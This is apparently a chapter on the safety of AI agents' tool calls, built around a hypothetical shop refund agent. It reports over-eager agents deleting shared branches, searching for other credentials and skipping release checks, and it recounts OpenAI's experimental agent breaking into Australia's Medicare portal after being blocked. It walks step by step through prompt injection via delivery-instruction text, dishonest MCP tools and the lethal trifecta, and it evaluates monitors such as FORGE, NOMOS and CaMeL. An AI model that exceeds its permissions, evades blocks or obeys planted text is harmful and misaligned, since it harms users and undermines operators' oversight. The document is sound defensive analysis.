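Some of the other evidence concerns different questions. CodeR, a software-repair system, solved 22% of its tasks with a dependency graph and 10% without it, but removing the graph took away the agents' plan as well as the order of their work. MegaAgent finished in 800 seconds with parallel scheduling and 4,505 seconds without it, which shows a gain in speed but doesn't show what causes failures. The CAID result is more relevant because it compares shared and isolated copies directly, but the STORM study didn't reproduce it.

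A better test would run the same agents on the same tasks, first concurrently and then one after another. Failures that disappeared in the second run would be due to concurrency. The CoAgent experiment did this and found a very large effect, but on tasks designed to conflict. Khan's finding that stale data sometimes made no difference suggests the effect would be smaller in ordinary work. The evidence shows that concurrency can make competent agents fail, but not that it explains most coordination failures.

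Yang and colleagues also argue that better models won't remove the need for special controls, because conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. The canary case partly supports this, since each agent acted correctly on the information it had. A more careful model could have read the image of `geo` again just before finishing and noticed the repair if it had already happened, but another agent could still have changed the image just after that read.

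## How do direct tool calls cause harm?

The refund agent can harm the shop even if it works alone, every reply arrives and its calls run in the right order. This can happen in four ways. The agent may make a mistake or do more than anyone asked. Text in a tool's result may steer the agent, which is called prompt injection. A tool, or the server behind it, may be designed to deceive the agent. Or the agent may make several calls that are each acceptable but do harm together.

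### Valid arguments and borrowed authority

A call that passes the schema check may still be unauthorised, because authorisation depends on whether someone with the right to make the decision has made it. The text of a call to `issue_refund` does not record who wanted the refund or why.

The payment service also can't use the agent's credential to check whether this customer is entitled to a refund. The credential proves only that the shop lets this agent pay refunds.

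An agent can therefore use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The refund agent serves every customer, so it needs a credential that lets `get_customer` open any record. Customer C-218 has a right to see only their own. If this customer asks for the address of C-219 and the agent makes the call, the database returns the address because the arguments are valid and the agent has permission to read that record. The customer could not have obtained the address directly, and did not need a stolen password to get it through the agent. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy because it holds powers for one party's purposes and uses them for another's.

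An agent can also treat another agent's decision as the user's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this happens in its programming agent, which can hand parts of a job to helpers called subagents. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so a task the main agent came up with itself looks like one the user ordered. If the shop's main agent decided on its own to refund every late parcel and passed each refund to a subagent, the subagent would receive an instruction to refund A-1043 and would have no reason to question it.

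Under the company's rule for such cases, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user agrees to it, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. The shop's position is more complicated than a programmer's because the customer can request a refund but only the shop can grant one.

### Mistaken and over-eager calls

Anthropic distinguishes two ways an agent can do damage while trying to help. It can make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. It can also be over-eager, understanding the goal but going further than the user would approve.

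Suppose the customer ordered the same lamp twice, and the carrier delivered one and lost the other. An agent that refunds the delivered lamp has made an honest mistake. An over-eager agent refunds the right lamp, notices that two of the customer's earlier parcels came late, and refunds those as well. The order numbers and prices in its refund calls are correct. The customer is unlikely to complain, so the shop may not find out until it checks its accounts.

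Over-eager actions are hard to catch because they resemble ordinary problem-solving. Anthropic keeps an internal log of them. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database (one in live use). Anthropic describes the migrations only as attempted, so the case does not show that an agent destroyed production data.

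The company also gives five examples adapted from the log:

| Situation | What the agent did | What the user had not approved |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" | It listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern | Deleting shared branches, since the user may have meant only local ones |
| The user said "cancel my job" | It picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Deleting that particular job, which may have been someone else's |
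| A login error interrupted a task | It searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | Using credentials that may have been meant for other work |
| The agent wanted to share a script to find a fault | It wrote a command to post the script on an outside website | Publishing code that may have been confidential |
| A check failed before a software release | It tried again with an option that skips the check | Releasing software without the check |

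These are Anthropic's accounts of its own product, edited to illustrate what a new safety feature should block. They show what kinds of error occur but not how often. To test the feature, the company collected 52 real over-eager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. It doesn't report how many sessions it searched, so readers can't work out how common such actions are.

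In the last three examples, the agent found a way to deal with an obstacle or a need of its own, and the user had given no instruction that it could have misread. In June 2026, an agent at OpenAI did the same on a larger scale, outside the company's own systems.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and its Statistics Reporting Service is a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

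The agent had trouble finding the figures. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents that the government tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal, where it found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It used this weakness to read internal program files and settings, and it wrote a small test file to the server.

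The portal's software accepted these instructions, just as the payment service would accept a well-formed refund call. That didn't make them authorised. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The main facts of the intrusion are therefore not in dispute, but some details are less certain:

| Question | What the accounts say |
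|---|---|
| Did the agent enter without authorisation? | OpenAI and the Australian government agree that it did |
| Did it open patients' records? | OpenAI found no evidence of this, and the government believes that it did not |
| Did it obtain credentials? | OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence of this, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved |
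| Did agents misuse other government sites? | The deputy prime minister at first called activity on three other sites normal, but OpenAI later reported that agents had used an exposed access key at one of them |
| Was it the first hack of a government website by an AI agent? | News reports describe it as possibly the first, which nobody has established |

In the government's first account, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had run into blocks and found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that the breach "could be" the first known case of its kind.

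Nobody stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, almost two months later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and staff opened the message the next day. The investigation also had to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

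If OpenAI's account is right, the agent was over-eager and no attacker was directing it. OpenAI says the agent was still looking for the spending figures when it examined the portal's source code, but the company is the only source for that explanation. The model was experimental and had fewer safeguards, so the case can't show how often released products behave this way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told a parliamentary hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of its own conversation records and found no similar case on Australian sites. This suggests that such intrusions are rare, though Anthropic, like OpenAI, was reporting on its own models.

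OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. According to Infobae, the government announced in November that developers would have to report such incidents immediately.

### Prompt injection in a tool's result

In the Medicare case, the task came from the agent's own developer. Prompt injection lets an outsider supply a task through data that the agent has good reason to read.

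When customers order from the shop, they can type delivery instructions for the driver. The carrier stores this text with the parcel, and `check_shipment` returns it along with the parcel's position. A dishonest customer could use the field to leave a message for the agent, worded as if it came from the shop and telling it to pay a refund of 400 dollars. The attack would then proceed as follows:

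1. The agent calls `check_shipment` to find the lamp, as it should.
2. The carrier's server returns an honest result, which includes the customer's text.
3. The harness adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model.
4. The model treats the text as an instruction and writes a call to `issue_refund` for 400 dollars.
5. The harness checks the call against the schema, finds nothing wrong and runs it.

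The shop's agent makes the payment with its own credential. The attacker can trigger the payment by writing in a form, without breaking into the shop's systems.

The fourth step can happen because of how language models receive text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that software joins the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of web pages or emails into one sequence of tokens. The model can't reliably tell from the sequence which instructions it should follow. A developer can lower the risk by telling it to ignore commands in tool results, but nobody can test the endless ways to phrase a command.

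Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally strict separation. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. The two can overlap at the shop, since a dishonest customer could both write to the agent in the chat and leave text in the delivery instructions.

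Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against many commercial products. Willison lists 14 cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator in February 2025, and three more from the weeks before his article. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the channel through which stolen data could leave. Closing the channel protects the data but does not make the model better at recognising a false instruction.

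Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* summarises a later demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The security company PromptArmor showed that a web page offering technical guidance could carry instructions in type too small for a person to notice. The agent followed the instructions, gathered credentials and code from the user's files and sent them out through its browser. These demonstrations show that the attacks work on real products, but not how often criminals succeed with them, because the people who carried out the demonstrations were looking for weaknesses to report.

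### What a success rate means over many attempts

Testers usually measure prompt injection by the share of attempts in which the agent does what the planted text demands. That figure can be misleading without the number of attempts that an attacker may make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

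because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If each malicious message has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who places 100 small orders, each with such a message in the delivery instructions, has a 63% chance that at least one will work. To keep that chance down to 1%, the shop would need an agent on which only about one attempt in 10,000 works.

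Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that has ignored a message once will probably ignore it again, so 100 copies achieve less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the message can achieve more. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of attempts and gave the attacker the same freedom to adapt.

The same arithmetic applies to products that screen text for attacks. Willison is suspicious of sellers who claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker needs only 14 attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Such a screen still helps against people who try once and give up.

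### Dishonest tools

An attacker who plants a message in the delivery instructions exploits a tool that works as intended. The operator of the server that provides the tool can also deceive the agent, and has more ways to do so, because the operator writes both the tool's description and its results. The model can't check either against the tool's code.

The shop might connect its agent to a cheap parcel-tracking service that offers a `check_shipment` tool. The service could deceive the agent in several ways:

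- The description could present the tool as a simple lookup while the code also passes customers' details to another company.
- The description could contain instructions to the model. These would reach the context before the agent had called anything.
- The results could be false. If the service reported every parcel as lost, the agent would follow the shop's refund policy correctly and pay for lamps that had arrived.

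The last deception contains no hidden command, so a filter that looked for instructions in the results would miss it. The model would have reasoned well from what it received. Only a second source, such as the carrier's own records, could expose the lie.

MCP's annotations, the labels with which a server describes a tool's behaviour, show how a false description can also disable a safeguard. The protocol has four annotations that bear on risk. A post by the Model Context Protocol project explains their defaults, which assume the worst about a tool whose developer has left them out. Each one could influence a harness that believed it:

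| Annotation | Default | False claim | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | The tool only reads | The harness skips confirmation and the tool changes data |
| `destructiveHint` | True | Changes only add data | The tool deletes data without a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Repeating a call is safe | The harness retries after a timeout and pays twice |
| `openWorldHint` | True | The tool deals only with a closed set of data | The harness doesn't examine the result for planted instructions |

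The project gives the hypothetical example of a server that declares a tool read-only and then deletes the user's files. When developers first proposed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The developers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

According to the post, most clients generally trust a server simply because the user installed it. That is a weak basis for trust if the user chose the server by its description. The model's own choice is no safer, since Wang's experiment showed that praise in tool listings can easily sway it.

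### Calls that do harm only together

Some harm is visible only when several calls are considered together. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to 50 dollars without asking an employee. A customer wants 120 dollars back for a chair, and the agent pays it in three refunds of 40. A rule that checks one call at a time would approve all three, even though a refund of 120 dollars should have gone to an employee.

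Data theft often has the same structure. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all. The refund agent has all three:

| Capability | Where the refund agent gets it |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | `get_customer` and `get_order` |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Customers' messages and the delivery instructions in `check_shipment` |
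| Communication with the outside | `send_email` |

An attacker could plant instructions for the agent to look up another customer and include that customer's details in its next email. The agent would then call `get_customer` followed by `send_email`, both of which it uses routinely. The lookup alone would reveal nothing outside the shop, and the email would be harmless without the private details.

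To prevent this, the shop could limit `get_customer` to the record of the customer in the current conversation, so that the agent could not retrieve anyone else's data. Removing the address field from `send_email`, so that messages go only to that customer, would be less effective because the customer may be the attacker and would still receive the stolen details.

Taking away any one of the three capabilities blocks this kind of theft, but it doesn't make an agent safe in general. The planted request for a 400-dollar refund can work on an agent that has no access to private data or email, as long as the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that can make payments.

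A single server can supply the whole combination. Willison describes a case in which GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read public issues (reports that anyone can file about a program), access private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes that may be visible to others). An attacker could file an issue whose text led the agent to copy private material into a public pull request.

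More often, users assemble the combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol project describes a demonstration in which researchers planted text in a calendar event. The agent read it through a calendar server and acted on it with a separate tool that ran code on the user's computer. The code tool mattered most because a program with unrestricted access to a computer can both find private files and send them away. The project concludes that risk is a property of the whole session, because whether a tool such as email search is safe depends on what else the agent can do.

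This makes it hard to review tools individually. The 58 tools in Anthropic's earlier example can form 1,653 pairs and 30,856 groups of three. Nobody could examine them all by hand, so labelling each tool by the capabilities it adds is more practical. Developers from GitHub, OpenAI and elsewhere have proposed such annotations for MCP, although a malicious server could supply false labels here too.

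Outside communication is the easiest capability to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even one meant to load images, and so can a link that the user clicks. A shop that removed `send_email` might still leak data if its chat window can load images from any address.

The tool that completes the combination may also look harmless. An earlier version of the refund agent might have worked only from forms filled in by employees, with `get_customer` and `send_email` but no access to outside text. Adding `check_shipment` would give it a fixed lookup that changes nothing at the carrier, but would also bring customers' delivery instructions into the context, where they would remain while the agent decided whose record to open and what to put in the next email.

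## Can fixed rules decide which calls are allowed?

A planted message can lead the refund agent to request a 400-dollar payment, but another program has to carry out the request and can check it against fixed rules first. The rules are ordinary code, so planted text can't change them, and they give the same answer for the same facts. However, code can't use judgement in cases its author didn't foresee.

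### How a rule check works

The harness passes each proposed call to a monitor, a program that decides whether the call may run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE. Its inputs are the tool's name and arguments, the verified identity of whoever the agent is working for, and a record of earlier messages, calls and results.

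If any rule forbids the call, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule forbids it and at least one allows it, the call runs. If no rule applies, FORGE follows a default the operator chose. The shop could set the default to refuse writes and allow reads.

The monitor also needs a reliable source for its facts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a monitor that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the model writes that a manager has approved a payment, the monitor's records don't change.

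When the monitor blocks a call, it returns an error in place of the tool's result. A useful error identifies the rule and shows that the call didn't run, so the agent can look for a permitted way to continue. In one FORGE test, agents needed a supervisor's approval before they could look up drug labels. Over 15 runs, FORGE blocked 40 requests made before approval. The agents then obtained approval and tried again, and they reached the right answer in all 15 runs.

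An agent can also react badly to a refusal. In a test of NOMOS, the user asked an agent to delete file 11, but the monitor wrongly blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which NOMOS allowed because the user's message contained a "1" as a list number.

### Three rules for the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants its agent to verify the customer's identity first, refund each order at most once, and send nothing outside after reading private data unless an employee approves. In Datalog, the rule language that FORGE uses, these could look like this:

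```
Deny(a) :- NeedsIdentity(a), not SignedIn().
Deny(a) :- IssueRefund(a, order), AlreadyRefunded(order).
Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a), PrivateDataRead(), not Approved(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line forbids call *a* if it needs a verified customer and nobody has signed in. The shop lists `get_order`, `get_customer` and `issue_refund` as calls that need a verified customer. The sign-in comes from the shop's login page.

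On Monday, customer C-218 signs in and reports the missing lamp:

| Call | On record before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` for A-1043 | C-218 has signed in | Allow |
| `get_customer` for C-218 | The agent has read private data | Allow |
| `check_shipment`, `check_policy` | The same | Allow |
| `issue_refund` for A-1043, 40 dollars | No refund for A-1043 | Allow |
| `send_email` to C-218 | An employee has approved this message | Allow |

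On Tuesday, the customer starts a new conversation and says that the money never came:

| Call | On record before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` for A-1043 | C-218 has signed in | Allow |
| `issue_refund` for A-1043, 40 dollars | Monday's refund | Refuse |
| `send_email` to C-218 | Private data read, no approval for this message | Refuse |

The two `issue_refund` calls are identical, so a monitor that checks only the call itself must allow both or refuse both. To tell them apart, it needs a record of earlier calls that persists after the conversation ends. It must also distinguish a second refund from a retry. If the harness resends Monday's call with the original idempotency key because the reply was lost, the monitor should allow it.

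Under the third rule, an employee would have to approve every email, because the refund agent always looks up the order before it writes to the customer. A narrower rule would have to depend on what is in the message and where it came from.

### Where the rules come from

The operator's programmers can write the rules by hand. This gives them full control, but they have to update the code whenever the shop changes its terms.

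A language model can instead translate a policy that the shop has already written for its employees into rules. The model may omit or misread a condition, so someone has to check the translation. Yu and colleagues compared 10 translated rules with 16 hand-written ones in tests with simulated airline customers. Agents completed 47.6% of tasks with the translated rules and 42.8% with the hand-written ones, so translation did not reduce task completion there.

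The third source is the user's request. Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, can have a model write rules for each task. If the user asks the agent to pay Anna, the rules can allow a payment to Anna and no one else. But many requests don't name the recipient. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a test in which planted text tries to divert an agent from ordinary work. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs without protection and 5.6% with Progent. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two requests, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". That request contained no account number, so the rules couldn't exclude the attacker's account.

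No attack succeeded against NOMOS, whose rules came from a written policy. The policy allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had dealt with before. But when the task was to pay a bill stored in a file, this rule also blocked the legitimate payment, because the account number appeared only in the file. This comparison comes from NOMOS's developers. Progent's developers report better results for Progent than this comparison does, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding.

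The shop can't take its rules from the customer's request alone, because a customer has no authority to grant a refund. The request could only narrow what the shop already allows.

### FORGE: rules about what influenced a call

FORGE records provenance, meaning which sources a value or a decision came from. It draws every message, call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events that it may have influenced. Rules can then follow the arrows back over any number of steps. A narrower version of the email rule could be:

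```
Untrusted(e) :- CustomerText(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Private(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).
Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a), Untrusted(a), Private(a), not Approved(a).
```

The second line makes an event untrusted if it depends on an untrusted event. If `check_shipment` returns a customer's delivery instructions and the model then writes an email, the email is untrusted. If the agent has also read a customer record, the last line blocks the email until an employee approves it.

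This rule still blocks too many calls. FORGE has no access to the model's internals, so it treats everything in the context as a possible influence on each new message. Once the agent has read the delivery instructions, every later call counts as untrusted, even if it is correct.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. The strict set, taken from a system called FIDES, blocks any consequential call after the agent has read untrusted content. The other set looks at the individual action and its arguments. It allows a call if the user requested the effect and the target comes from an acceptable source, even if the context also contains untrusted text. A GPT-4o agent gave these results when the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

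| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model picks the allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, rules on arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The rules on arguments stopped about as many attacks as the strict rules and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. They still lowered the task completion rate by 21 percentage points when there was no attack.

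In another test, rules helped agents complete more tasks. τ²-bench simulates customers of an airline and a shop, and an agent that breaks the company's policy often fails the task as a result. Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini lost 1.5 points. A refusal can help because it gives the agent a chance to correct a mistake before the database changes. The median check took less than a millisecond.

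### NOMOS: turning a written policy into checked rules

NOMOS, developed at the company Corners, translates a policy in four steps:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
3. A program repairs or rejects rules that can't work and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
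4. The program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third step is necessary because a monitor will enforce even an absurd rule. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that, until the user was authenticated, blocked every tool, including the two that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first call. NOMOS detects this problem by comparing the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition, and unblocks any tool that appears in both groups.

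Other faulty rules required the user's confirmation just to look something up or tested an argument that the tool didn't have. Of 79 proposed airline rules, 29 had a structural fault of this kind. After NOMOS removed these and merged duplicates, 10 rules remained. In a separate test without any of the checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could never work.

A rule can pass these checks and still contradict the policy. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. NOMOS applies new rules to recordings of earlier runs to catch such errors. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

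On τ²-bench, with an open model of 26 billion weights as the agent, NOMOS cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made a third as many state-changing calls. The share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% for the shop, but either change could be due to chance. The airline agent did become more consistent, as its chance of completing a task three times in a row rose from 23% to 37%.

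The results on AgentDojo vary much more by type of work:

| Work | Attacks, no rules | Attacks, NOMOS | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Only the tasks in the last two columns were free of attacks. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, so a rule that accepts only named recipients rarely blocks a legitimate payment. A Slack user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted, and the agent has to find the link by reading messages. An attacker's link can reach the agent the same way, and the rule can't distinguish the two.

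AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, already knowing the attacks. The airline and retail policies came from τ²-bench, so those results are less open to the objection that the rules were written to fit the attacks. Yu and colleagues haven't released the monitor's code, so other researchers can inspect the rules but can't fully repeat the tests.

### Agenra: permissions that run out

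Some permissions can be used up, such as when a shop lets an agent issue one refund per order. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such permissions and a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

Their main example is an agent that has to send Alice a public summary of a confidential report. The application specifies four conditions:

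- **Recipient:** The address must match the one that a designated directory lookup returned.
- **Origin:** The text must come from the tool that removes the confidential fields. Identical text from another tool doesn't qualify.
- **Quota:** The agent may send one message. Both the user's permissions and the application's own limits have to allow it.
- **Approval:** A reviewer can approve one exact call, and the approval is valid once.

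Agenra deducts a call from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't give it back if the tool fails. For the refund agent, this would prevent a second payment after a timeout. But if the first request never arrived, the customer wouldn't get the refund unless the harness resent the original call with its key.

Changing such permissions can have surprising effects. Suppose a customer may get one refund for a chair and one for a lamp, and the monitor uses the first permission in its list that fits:

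| Permissions, in order | Lamp, then chair | Lamp twice |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chair, one for the lamp | Both allowed | Second refused |
| One for either item, one for the lamp | Chair refused | Both allowed |

Widening the first permission breaks a sequence that used to work, because refunding the lamp now uses up the wider permission and the remaining one doesn't cover the chair. The change also lets the agent refund the lamp twice.

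Agenra can check a revision for the first kind of problem before the developer installs it. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions, of which 21 kept every old sequence working and 30 didn't. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the report agent's quota from one message to two keeps every old sequence working but also allows a second message.

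The proofs show that no permission exceeds its quota, that each approval covers at most one call, and that an argument came from the declared tool. They assume that the monitor handles one call at a time and that the surrounding Python code translates the policy correctly.

The trials with live agents were small and used an earlier version of Agenra without the origin rule. Without protection, attacks led a Qwen model to send the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it, but a simple hand-written check worked equally well. Without attacks, both models completed every delivery, with or without a monitor. Under attack, Qwen completed 5 of 20 and Hermes 10 of 20, regardless of the monitor, so the attacks caused the failed deliveries. In GitHub tasks with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, so those trials couldn't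 show a benefit from monitoring.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

FORGE, NOMOS and Agenra check the calls of an agent whose plans may already follow an attacker's instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes CaMeL, a system in which a model writes the plan as a program from the user's request alone, before reading any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when necessary.

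Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan. It can still affect the values the program uses, such as an email address found in a document. CaMeL tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and the interpreter checks these tags before each call.

According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero with some models. It also lowered the share of tasks completed by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. In the main configuration, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

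Later researchers mostly object to what CaMeL requires or leaves out. Palumbo and colleagues point out that it restricts how developers can build the agent, whereas FORGE can monitor an existing one. Shivakumar and colleagues argue that labels on data don't limit how often an agent may act. They rebuilt their report task on CaMeL's policy engine, without its planner, and had to add code to track the recipient, quota and approvals. With that code, the engine made the right decision in all 384 test sequences, as did Agenra. CaMeL's engine can therefore enforce such limits, but developers have to write the tracking code themselves.

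CaMeL fits the refund agent imperfectly because it treats the request as trusted, and the customer who writes it may be dishonest. The shop would have to supply the trusted instruction itself, such as "settle this complaint under our refund policy". Even then, if a dishonest tracking service reported the lamp as lost, the program would follow its plan and pay the refund.

### Typed tools and a general shell

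A rule for `issue_refund` is easy to apply because the call includes the order and the amount. Programming agents often use a shell, a single tool that runs any command on a computer, and the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. For example, a command that starts a Python script doesn't show which files the script will read or which websites it will contact.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles this by running each command provisionally. The system gives the command a disposable layer over the real files and holds back its network requests. It observes which files the command reads and writes, translates this into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload", and applies the rules to them. If the rules allow every action, the system makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

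In Sistla and colleagues' example, a company inventory is sensitive, and the rules allow uploads of public files only:

| Command | Label of the report before the command | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and label the report sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, like the two refund calls, but here the monitor can distinguish them only by tracking the copy. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats data as having moved from the first to the second, so it sometimes blocks a harmless command.

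Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two sets of programming tasks. It blocked every attack it could fully trace, but also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The attack result excludes attacks through databases and background programs that Tether can't trace in detail, and attacks that broke no rule about data flow.

### What MCP's hints can contribute

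With typed tools, someone still has to tell the monitor what each tool does. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool with fewer effects than it really had, their monitor allowed a deletion that the policy didn't cover.

MCP servers can supply some of this information through four risk annotations, which the protocol treats as hints. If a server omits them, worst-case defaults apply. According to the Model Context Protocol project, many servers omit them, and applications differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

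A rule can safely use a hint from an untrusted server only to add restrictions. If the server marks a tool as destructive, the harness can ask the user for confirmation, which takes only an extra click if the hint is false. But if the harness skips confirmation because a tool is falsely marked as read-only, the user could lose files. The shop can rely on hints from servers it runs, as long as its developers keep those hints accurate.

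The project distinguishes hints, which help an application decide, from contracts, which have to hold whatever the server does. If the shop needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the project recommends blocking the tool's network access or isolating the tool.

### When the monitor enforces the wrong rule

FORGE guarantees that a forbidden call won't run if every relevant call reaches the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the rules forbid the right calls.

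The refund agent's three rules show the difference. Suppose a proof established that the monitor enforces them perfectly. It would still allow these calls:

| Call | Why the rules allow it | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| A 400-dollar refund for the 40-dollar lamp | The order has no earlier refund | Limit the refund to the price paid |
| `get_customer` for C-219 while C-218 is signed in | Someone has signed in | Open only the signed-in customer's record |
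| A refund before `check_shipment` | No rule mentions the parcel | Require a result showing that the parcel is lost |

The first call is the planted refund from the delivery instructions.

NOMOS had similar gaps in its banking test. Its rules allowed payments to people the account holder had paid before. In 11 of 140 attacked runs with a Llama model, the agent sent a total of $41,250 to such people on an attacker's instructions. Most of it was sent in a task where the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo counted none of these runs as successful attacks, because the money didn't reach the attacker's account.

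Adding a rule may close only part of a gap. Agenra's first policy checked that an outgoing message was public but not which tool had produced it. Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the calls from the agent trials and found five that the policy wrongly allowed, so they added the rule that the message must come from the approved tool. An attacker's text can still pass if the agent first runs it through that tool, and preventing this requires another rule about the tool's input.

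Rules can also be too strict. An airline's policy barred customers from modifying basic economy flights but let them change cabin. NOMOS blocked both. Yu and colleagues measured violations with hand-written rules that contained the same mistake, so the blocked cabin changes counted as correct.

Sometimes the policy is ambiguous. The airline required the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but it would have to decide whether each change needs its own "yes" or one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. Under the first reading, 66.3% of the unprotected agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8% under the second.

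Measuring what the rules miss requires a second set of rules, which may also be incomplete. Yu and colleagues first found that 3.3% of the retail agent's changes under NOMOS broke the policy. An audit then showed that their measuring rules didn't cover two of the policy's clauses, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. After they added both, the figure for the same recorded runs rose to 6.9%.

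## Where must a check sit to cover every action?

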